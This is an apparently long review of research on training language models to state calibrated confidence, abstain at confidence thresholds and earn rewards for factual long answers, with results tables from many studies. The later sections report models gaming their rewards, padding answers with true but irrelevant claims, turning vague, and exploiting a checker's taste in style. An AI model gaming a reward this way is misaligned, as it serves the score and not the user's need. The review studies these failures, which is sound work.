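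| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain | Right answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 63% | 0.72 | 0.084 | 0.41 → 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 56% | 0.79 | 0.101 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| Brier-based reward | 39.5% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.802 | 0.65 → 1.46 |
| Cross-entropy reward | 36.4% | 17% | 0.85 | 1.097 | 0.57 → 1.71 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 6% | 0.88 | 1.202 | 0.63 → 2.10 |
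| Steps, product | 38.5% | 17% | 0.88 | 0.806 | 0.63 → 1.40 |
| Steps, minimum | 38.4% | 22% | 0.86 | 0.683 | 0.62 → 1.23 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 16% | 0.74 | 0.515 | 1.11 → 1.86 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16% | 0.71 | 0.207 | 2.13 → 2.61 |

The researchers' headline comparison is 0.806 for the product version against 0.207 for GPT-5. These scores mean that the small model increased its ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much higher ratio and still gave more right answers per wrong one after the averaging. The older o4-mini also had a larger gain than GPT-5, so GPT-5 wasn't the hardest model to beat on this measure.

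The comparison is also uneven because Wu and colleagues trained the small model to state its confidence on mathematics and then tested it on mathematics, while they only prompted GPT-5, o4-mini and the other large models to state theirs. The results show that training can give a small model better discrimination than large models have when prompted, but not how well a large model would do with the same training.

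The fairest comparison is with the same small model trained only for correctness. Its accuracy was similar, but its calibration error was 56 per cent, against 18 per cent for the Brier version. On the easier AIME 2024 competition, the errors were 22 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, although it did not write out a confidence figure, so a developer who needs such a figure for mathematics may not need the model to write one.

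### Confidence in each step

In the step-level versions, the model attaches a confidence and a short explanation to each step, so a reader can see which part of a long solution to check, which isn't possible with a single figure for the whole solution. Wu and colleagues propose highlighting doubtful steps rather than deleting them, because deleting one would often make the rest unintelligible.

The training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so the program had to combine the model's confidence in each step into one overall confidence before scoring it. Multiplying the step confidences treats the steps as independent events that must all succeed. Ten steps at 80 per cent give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, which might be accurate for the whole solution even though 80 per cent is too high for many of the steps. If the program takes the minimum instead, the overall confidence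 can be 11 per cent only if the model gives some step 11 per cent, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step.

The test results fit this reasoning. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct, and the AUROC for steps was 0.79 with the minimum and 0.74 with the product, up from 0.62 before training. For whole answers, the product had the lower calibration error. Even with the minimum, the calibration error for steps was 26 per cent. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of only 13 per cent. However, its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence, so the error was low mainly because 89 per cent of its steps were correct. GPT-5 also had the correct final answer when it judged the steps, which could have influenced its judgements.

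The critic was not useful for judging individual steps. It predicts the final outcome rather than the correctness of each step, so its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that had caused it.

### What carried over to factual questions

Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA questions without further training. The Brier version answered 5.8 per cent correctly, compared with 6.2 per cent before training, so it had learned no new facts. But its stated confidence became more reliable, with calibration error falling from 82 to 46 per cent and AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70.

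The researchers describe this as a transferable skill, with calibration comparable to that of frontier models. The model did become less confident on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on, and it got better at separating its few right answers from its many wrong ones. But with a calibration error of 46 points and an accuracy of 6 per cent, it still stated about 50 per cent confidence on average. Stating zero confidence every time would have given it an error of only about 6 points. Among the frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error of 45 points, while Grok 4's was 31 and GPT-5's was 10.

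Training also prevented only some of the wrong answers. If a program withheld every answer below 50 per cent confidence, the trained model would still answer at least 40 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with at least 79 per cent before training. The critic transferred less well by most measures, with a calibration error of 67 per cent.

### Other shapes of reward

Different rewards can favor the same stated confidence but penalize errors in it differently. The Brier score penalizes a model equally for stating a confidence 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed a range of proper rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other. Models trained with rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence generally became more overconfident, as intended.

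In theory, the reward at the cautious end of the range never favours a worse answer, but the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it got only 33.1 per cent of easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53.1 per cent when trained on correctness alone. One possible reason is that it gives the model little reward for trying. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under the Brier-based reward and 0.3 under plain correctness.

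Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a more detailed target. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they differed in meaning, and used a set of questions with known answers to convert that spread into a probability of error. The reward was highest when the model stated a figure within 5 points of this target. They fixed the answers in advance, so the training couldn't encourage deliberate mistakes.

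The researchers compared the new target with a Brier reward on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual questions like those in training, calibration error was 7.2 per cent with the new target and 15.7 per cent with the Brier reward. On school mathematics, which the model hadn't trained on, the errors were 3.2 and 33.3 per cent. AUROC was almost the same for both rewards, so the new target made the stated confidence more accurate on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every sample, because the model will look certain.

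Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second confidence score, this one for its reasoning. They keep RLCR's reward but subtract a penalty. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the gap between the two scores, and when it is wrong, the penalty grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics, including reruns of RLCR and of Wu and colleagues' step-level method.

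| Reward | Mathematics: accuracy / calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% / 40% | 47.6% / 50% |
| Step-level confidence | 54.8% / 23% | 47.0% / 22% |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 22% | 46.0% / 20% |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 18% | 47.3% / 16% |

The reruns confirm that both earlier methods greatly improve calibration, but also suggest that this can reduce accuracy. RLCR lost about 2 points of accuracy here, and 7 points on mathematics when Lee and Lee used a Llama model, even though in theory its reward never favours a worse answer.

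RL-ARC's reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the model gets the highest reward by stating 40 per cent confidence. This understatement may help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't seem to explain the results. Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave a slightly lower calibration error on the other tests than using both penalties, even though that penalty alone doesn't change the confidence in the answer that gets the highest reward.

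### Does the stated confidence reflect anything inside the model?

All these rewards depend on the model's stated confidence and on whether its answer is right, or an estimate of whether it is. None of them checks how the model arrived at that confidence. The model might report an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, or it might learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and state lower confidence on those. Both strategies can earn a high reward, but the second may fail when the questions change.

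Some evidence suggests that models contain information they don't state. Damani and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of the model that had learned mathematics from correctness rewards. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the model's stated confidence. After RLCR, stated confidence reached 0.67. This would be expected if the reward had taught the model to report information it already had, but the 0.65 and 0.67 come from different models. A direct test would compare the internal signal with stated confidence in the same model, then change the signal and see whether stated confidence changed too.

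The written analyses can help a reader judge whether an answer is right. The researchers deleted the confidence figure from RLCR's responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with these responses than with responses that had no analysis, while a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with both. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used the analysis to choose its confidence figure.

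A sincere estimate should also guide what a model does. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports three ways in which language models act inconsistently with their stated confidence. When asked to place bets, they often bet against it. When they had a search tool, they sometimes failed to check answers they had called doubtful and looked up ones they had called certain. When a user challenged them, they defended low-confidence answers and abandoned high-confidence ones. Running these tests on a model trained with a Brier-based reward would show whether the training changes the model's decisions or only the confidence it states.

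A model's stated confidences can also contradict each other. If a model is 40 per cent sure that someone was born on 3 July, it should be at least 40 per cent sure that the person was born in July. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models gave the logically easier question a lower confidence 31 per cent of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration didn't reduce such contradictions. Its proposed reward penalises sets of confidences that would let an opponent place bets with a guaranteed profit, which improved consistency more than fine-tuning on the Brier score. Models trained with RLCR can also contradict themselves. When Damani and colleagues sampled conflicting answers to the same question, the stated confidences added up to roughly 100 per cent on HotpotQA but exceeded 100 per cent on unfamiliar datasets.

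A model's reported confidence may reflect how firmly it has settled on an answer more than whether the answer is right, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) claims. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem with the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer. For the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.72), but their calibration error was 36 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the model usually committing to an answer while reasoning, so that by the time it writes the answer down, the words are highly probable even if the answer is wrong. A Brier-based reward penalises commitment to a wrong answer on the training questions, but the remaining overconfidence on unfamiliar ones suggests that this correction carries over only partly.

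## Can one model adjust its caution to the stakes it is told?

Users can tell a model how sure it must be and let it decide whether to answer, instead of having it state its confidence and deciding for themselves whether to trust the answer. In its 2025 preprint, OpenAI proposed doing this with explicit confidence targets. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

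This is a ternary reward whose penalty sets the break-even point at t. An answer with a chance q of being right has an expected score of (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when q is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its formula and would put the break-even point at 67 per cent. Kalai and colleagues' April 2026 version in *Nature* uses 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that may be easier to understand, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t. If abstaining earns 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

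### Why the model needs to see the threshold

Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, an 80 per cent chance on each of another 30 and a 30 per cent chance on each of a final 30. The table shows its expected total score under three policies.

| Policy | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 71 | 42 | −16 | −190 |
| Answer the 70 likeliest | 62 | 54 | 38 | −10 |
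| Answer the 40 likeliest | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

A model that is told the threshold can switch policy and get the best score in every column. If it isn't told, it has to use one policy for every threshold, and no row is best in every column. Mohamadi and colleagues ran into this problem with their separately trained models, none of which did best at every penalty.

The advantage depends on whether the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and can compare that estimate with the number in the prompt.

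### Open-rubric tests

Kalai and colleagues call a test question "open-rubric" if it includes the rules for scoring the answer. They propose rewriting existing benchmarks in this form, because separate hallucination benchmarks rarely reach the main leaderboards. The same model could then guess when a test calls for its best guess and abstain when it would lose points for mistakes.

They tried this on SimpleQA with the four commercial models from their consistency-check experiment. The first two columns of results below show how each model's score changed when the prompt stated the scoring. The last column adds the consistency check, which makes the model abstain if its two answers to a question disagree.

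| Model | Right answers per 100: scoring unstated → t = 0 | Right minus wrong per 100: scoring unstated → t = 0.5 | Right minus wrong at t = 0.5, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 71 | 43 → 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 50 | 5 → 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 49 | 2 → 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 46 | 7 → 14 | 17 |

When the models were told to guess, only Claude got many more questions right. It had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, while the other three already attempted nearly all of them. With a penalty of 1, Grok's score improved most and Gemini's least.

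The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at t = 0.75 means that fewer than three in four attempted answers were right.

The significance tests compare each model's average score over 4,326 questions with and without the check. The researchers used a paired permutation test, which estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the check had no effect. The check improved all four models' scores at t = 0 and t = 0.5, with p-values below 0.00001. When the scoring was unstated, the check had lowered every model's accuracy, so the open rubric removed the reason to reject it. At t = 0, however, the model wasn't allowed to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers instead.

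### Following the number or reacting to the wording

A model may abstain more simply because the prompt mentions abstaining, without using the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of 500 factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

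Moon also used a test that doesn't require knowing how confident the model is. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a stricter one. The worst version broke this rule on 40 per cent of the questions. Even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether the model gave that answer. This suggests that poor self-knowledge wasn't the only problem.

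Larger open models did little better. In eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the same rise in t changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points. The commercial models in the *Nature* experiment responded more, but the studies don't show whether this was due to their size, training or something else.

A single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model can't use a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent.

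### I-CALM: changing only the prompt

If wording matters this much, a better prompt might improve abstention without any training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combined a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 70 per cent confident.

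After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been right. They measured targeting as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which is 1 for perfect abstention and about 0 for random abstention. For comparison, they also asked for confidence and withheld the least confident answers, so that both this method and I-CALM answered the same number of questions. These are the results on PopQA.

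| Model | Questions answered | Wrong, out of attempted answers: confidence cut-off / I-CALM | Targeting: confidence cut-off / I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% / 36% | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33% / 32% | 0.33 / 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57% / 52% | 0.28 / 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved targeting by 28.7 per cent over the strongest alternative. That figure is the average of an 8 per cent loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16 per cent gain for Gemini and a 78 per cent gain for Llama, so most of it comes from Llama, the weakest model. I-CALM was still much better than just inviting the models to say "I don't know", which led Llama to answer only 0.2 per cent of the questions.

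None of the three models met the 70 per cent standard that the points implied. Gemini came closest, with 68 per cent of its attempted answers right, while Llama had 48 per cent right.

The models also didn't calculate from the points when to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99 per cent sure, but its error rate on attempted questions stayed at about 42 per cent. That rate fell to 28.5 per cent when they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40. Abstaining was then worth far more than a right answer, so the model should have abstained every time, but it still gave 68 per cent of the answers it would have got right.

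### Why training on random thresholds failed

Training could in principle teach a model to use the number. Wu and colleagues tried this before turning to stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt and scored the response with the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on competition problems.

The model refused about equally often whatever threshold it saw. It refused too often at t = 0, where refusing can never help, which often made it less accurate than a model trained with an ordinary binary reward. The researchers concluded that random thresholds had made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. Mohamadi and colleagues, who had a similar problem, suggested that one model might lack the capacity to adapt to every level of risk tolerance.

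In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As Che and colleagues also found, this can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, the only part of the reward that depends on t. The table shows the advantage of an abstention in a group of eight responses.

| Eight responses | t | With division | Without division |
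|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 4 abstained | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| | 0.9 | +1.00 | +4.50 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstained | 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| | 0.9 | +0.89 | +4.25 |

With division, the threshold affects the advantage only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When He and colleagues reran the earlier method, such groups were rare from the start and became rarer. Most groups eventually had only one outcome and so provided no training signal. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

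### How RLEC restores the signal

He and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), leaves out the division. This creates a new difficulty, because the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. A few questions with high thresholds could then dominate each update and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b;
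- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b−1);
- an abstention earns 0.

All the rewards for a given threshold shrink by the same factor, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when q is greater than t. With b = 0, the rewards don't change. With b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1. For example, at t = 0.9 the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large early penalties teach the model to treat thresholds differently, and the smaller later ones keep training stable. Removing the division and raising b both seem to matter. When the researchers restored the division or kept b at 1 throughout, the model abstained at almost the same rate across thresholds. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

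They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, using thresholds from 0 to 0.9. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with a binary reward, TruthRL's reward or Wu and colleagues' earlier method hardly changed as the threshold rose.

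The next table compares RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence. A program withheld RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the threshold, t. The "shortfall" is how far accuracy on attempted questions fell below t, or zero if accuracy reached t. The score gives a right answer 1 − t and a wrong answer −t. Both measures are averaged over ten thresholds, with the questions from all the benchmarks pooled.

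| Model | Training | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall, in percentage points | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Correctness only | 58.2% | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| | RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| 30 billion | Correctness only | 64.0% | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| | RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 23.6 |
| | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 26.1 |

RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy at both sizes and lost little or no accuracy. The smaller RLCR model still scored higher, because RLEC met its targets partly by withholding more answers that would have been useful. But RLEC allowed finer control, since the RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths. On competition mathematics, RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range it hadn't seen in training.

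The pooled figures don't show how poor the results were on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger RLEC model missed its targets by an average of 37 points and scored −13.2, worse than if it had refused every question. So it still answered many questions whose answers it didn't know, the kind of hallucination confidence targets were meant to prevent. He and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

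He and colleagues' claim that RLEC is the first successful training of this kind is plausible, and another experiment supports part of their diagnosis. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with the same rewards as RLEC at b = 1, but without the division. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by only 2.0 points. The share changed by 2.2 points for a control model whose reward ignored the stated threshold. The experiment used only 504 training questions, so it isn't a full test, but the result is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that b = 1 is too weak a signal on its own.

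RLEC also needs testing with different prompts, because He and colleagues used the same wording in training and evaluation. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at four thresholds. It answered 64 per cent of questions at t = 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75. After Moon added a request for a short reply, the model answered 93 per cent of questions.

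Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommended applying the threshold outside the model. This can avoid the fragility, but the result still depends on how well the system estimates whether each answer is right. When Moon calibrated such an estimate on trivia questions and used it on PopQA at t = 0.75, the system scored below zero, which is worse than if it had refused every question. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector that beat a simpler filter on trivia questions, but it also scored below zero on a second set of questions.

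### Who should choose the threshold?

Users often know better than developers how much harm a mistake would do, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. If they don't, someone else must choose a default. A company that builds a tool for checking drug doses could put a high threshold in its hidden instructions, but a general chatbot has no obvious default.

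Percentages may also be a poor way to ask users how cautious a model should be. A threshold of 90 per cent penalises a mistake three times as heavily as one of 75 per cent, though the two look fairly close. People may find it easier to choose the penalty directly, by saying how many right answers would make up for one wrong one. These experiments tested how models respond to thresholds, not whether ordinary users can choose ones that match their needs.

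Some preferences don't fit into one number. Overstating how much weight a lift can carry is more dangerous than understating it, even though both answers are wrong. The consequences of getting no answer matter too. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who needs to know the deadline for filing a legal complaint. If the deadline is close and they can't afford a lawyer, an uncertain answer from someone who recently filed a similar case may be better than none. A model could take this into account only if the user explained the situation or the model asked about it.

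## How can a long answer be rewarded for being true?

A confidence threshold can determine whether a model answers or declines a single question, but a biography answers many questions at once. The model may have reliable information about a person's birthplace, uncertain information about their university and none about their spouse. A good biography would give the birthplace, flag the university as uncertain and leave out the spouse, so it can't be classed as simply an answer or an abstention.

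A single right-or-wrong label doesn't fit long text. Suppose a biography makes 50 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. Only about 8 per cent of biographies like this would be free of errors, so a strict grader would fail nearly all of them. It would also give a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that was entirely made up. There is also no single reference answer to compare with, because many different biographies of the same person can be good.

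Training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't seem to make long answers more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Web evidence supported 55.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's claims but only 44.7 per cent of those from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers suspect this is because reinforcement learning for reasoning models has concentrated on mathematics and code.

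### From a paragraph to a score

The usual solution is to score each claim separately. Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and died in Paris in 1934." An automatic fact-checker handles it in four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into six claims: the place and year of birth, the two prizes, and the place and year of death.
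2. A search program looks for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model reads the evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, so the evidence wouldn't support Paris.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score. Here, five of six claims are supported, or 83 per cent.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used checkers. FActScore splits text in a way that suits only biographies. SAFE works on other subjects, replaces vague references such as "she" with names, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one. It has no relevance check because its developers argued that SAFE's check also removed many claims worth checking.

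### Ten claims or three?

Suppose answer A makes ten claims, nine of them true, and answer B makes three claims, all true. The formula in the last step determines which gets the higher score.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Number of true claims | 9 | 3 | A |
| F1, expecting 10 true claims | 0.90 | 0.46 | A |
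| F1, expecting 3 true claims | 0.95 | 1.00 | B |
| 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | B |

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true can raise its score by dropping every claim it is unsure of, which encourages short answers. Rewarding the number of true claims instead encourages padding, because false claims aren't penalized and each extra true one raises the score. F1 combines the two measures by taking the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are true and the number of true claims divided by an expected number, with the second ratio capped at 1. But someone has to choose the expected number, and that choice can determine which of two answers scores higher.

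Padding can also raise the share of true claims. If A included ten more statements that were almost certain to be true, its share would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, but the false claim would still be there.

Answer A has six more true claims than Answer B and one more false one, so it is better unless the extra false claim does more than six times as much harm as a true claim does good. We can't tell whether it does by counting claims, because a wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose each count as one error.

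### What models learned from these rewards

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With F supported claims out of T in total, an answer earned

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to the share of true claims. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but also favours longer answers. A single true claim earns 0.5, while ten true claims earn 0.91. Answer A would earn 0.82 and B 0.75, which reverses their order. The second term rewards detail, though each extra claim adds less than the one before. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and useful.

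The researchers varied the weights λ and μ. The table shows averages over the six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
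| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for share and detail produced the most accurate answers, with 63 per cent more supported claims than the original model's. Yet GPT-4o judged these answers the worst, because the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

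The relevance term largely stopped the padding, but accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower than with the reward for share and detail. Some incentive to pad remained, since a large weight on detail brought the padding back, and Amatya and colleagues found that this kind of reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Because the terms are added together, more detail can also make up for a false claim. A reward that withholds credit for usefulness after a factual error would prevent this.

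Chen and colleagues tried a simpler method, but it made answers too brief. They sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most accurate one. The share of supported claims rose to 55.9 per cent, but the number per answer fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, and combines it with a penalty for long or repetitive answers and a reward for general quality. Unlike counting the answer's own claims, a checklist can show what the answer left out, but a person or program must first decide which facts belong on it.

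### What checking costs and gets wrong

The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen and colleagues' training run needed roughly 16,000 answers, which would have taken 22 days to check one at a time. They reduced the time to under five seconds per answer by running many steps in parallel, but they needed 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone. They cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer, or about $64,000 for a run of this size. They did not have people verify their results.

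Automatic checkers also make mistakes, more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, 97 per cent of the claims VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were 35 per cent of those it had rejected. Used as a reward, VeriScore would penalise a model for stating true but poorly documented facts and push it towards well-known ones.

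The result also depends on which source the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The Wikipedia passages supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Splitting an answer into claims is unreliable too. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

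Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two researchers agreed on only 78 per cent of them, and both thought that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims.

### Paying only when nothing is contradicted

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scores the whole answer without splitting it. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a search program selected the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared them with the answer in one pass. Training this way was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

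The researchers compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B. In the next table, the error rate for long answers is the share of claims that evidence doesn't support. The error rate for short answers is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

| Training | Long answers: error rate | Short answers: error rate | AlpacaEval (preference) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
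| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training on accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reports relative reductions in hallucination rates of 39.3 per cent for long answers and 54.4 per cent for short ones, or about 24 and 33 percentage points. Much of the reduction for short answers came from the model declining to answer. After training, it declined 55 per cent of the questions in PopQA and 28 per cent of those in GPQA, the two short-answer tests. Among the questions it attempted, the error rate fell by only about 23 per cent on each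 test.

The result for long answers is harder to explain by the model declining to answer. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. So the model mostly removed claims that the evidence didn't support, although about five unsupported claims per biography remained.

The general quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 10, so training on its ratings would do little to discourage such errors.

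### Why padding stopped paying

Under Binary RAR, answer A gets a reward of 0 because it contains a false claim. Adding ten safe statements would raise a graded reward, but the binary reward would still be 0. To get any reward, the model has to remove or correct the false claim.

Training with the graded VeriScore reward led the model to write vaguer answers or add irrelevant facts, and its AlpacaEval score dropped by 12.5 points. The researchers also tried three variations to find out which part of Binary RAR mattered:

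- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50 per cent still left the reward sensitive to writing style, and the answers became less useful.
- Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led to true but less relevant statements.
- Asking the same checker for a rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's taste in style.

A pass-or-fail reward isn't enough by itself. The checker also has to judge the whole answer and fail it if anything contradicts the retrieved passages. Checking for contradictions also removes some noise, because if all the passages are irrelevant, every answer gets the same reward and the question has no effect on training. But an invented detail can pass if no retrieved passage mentions the subject.

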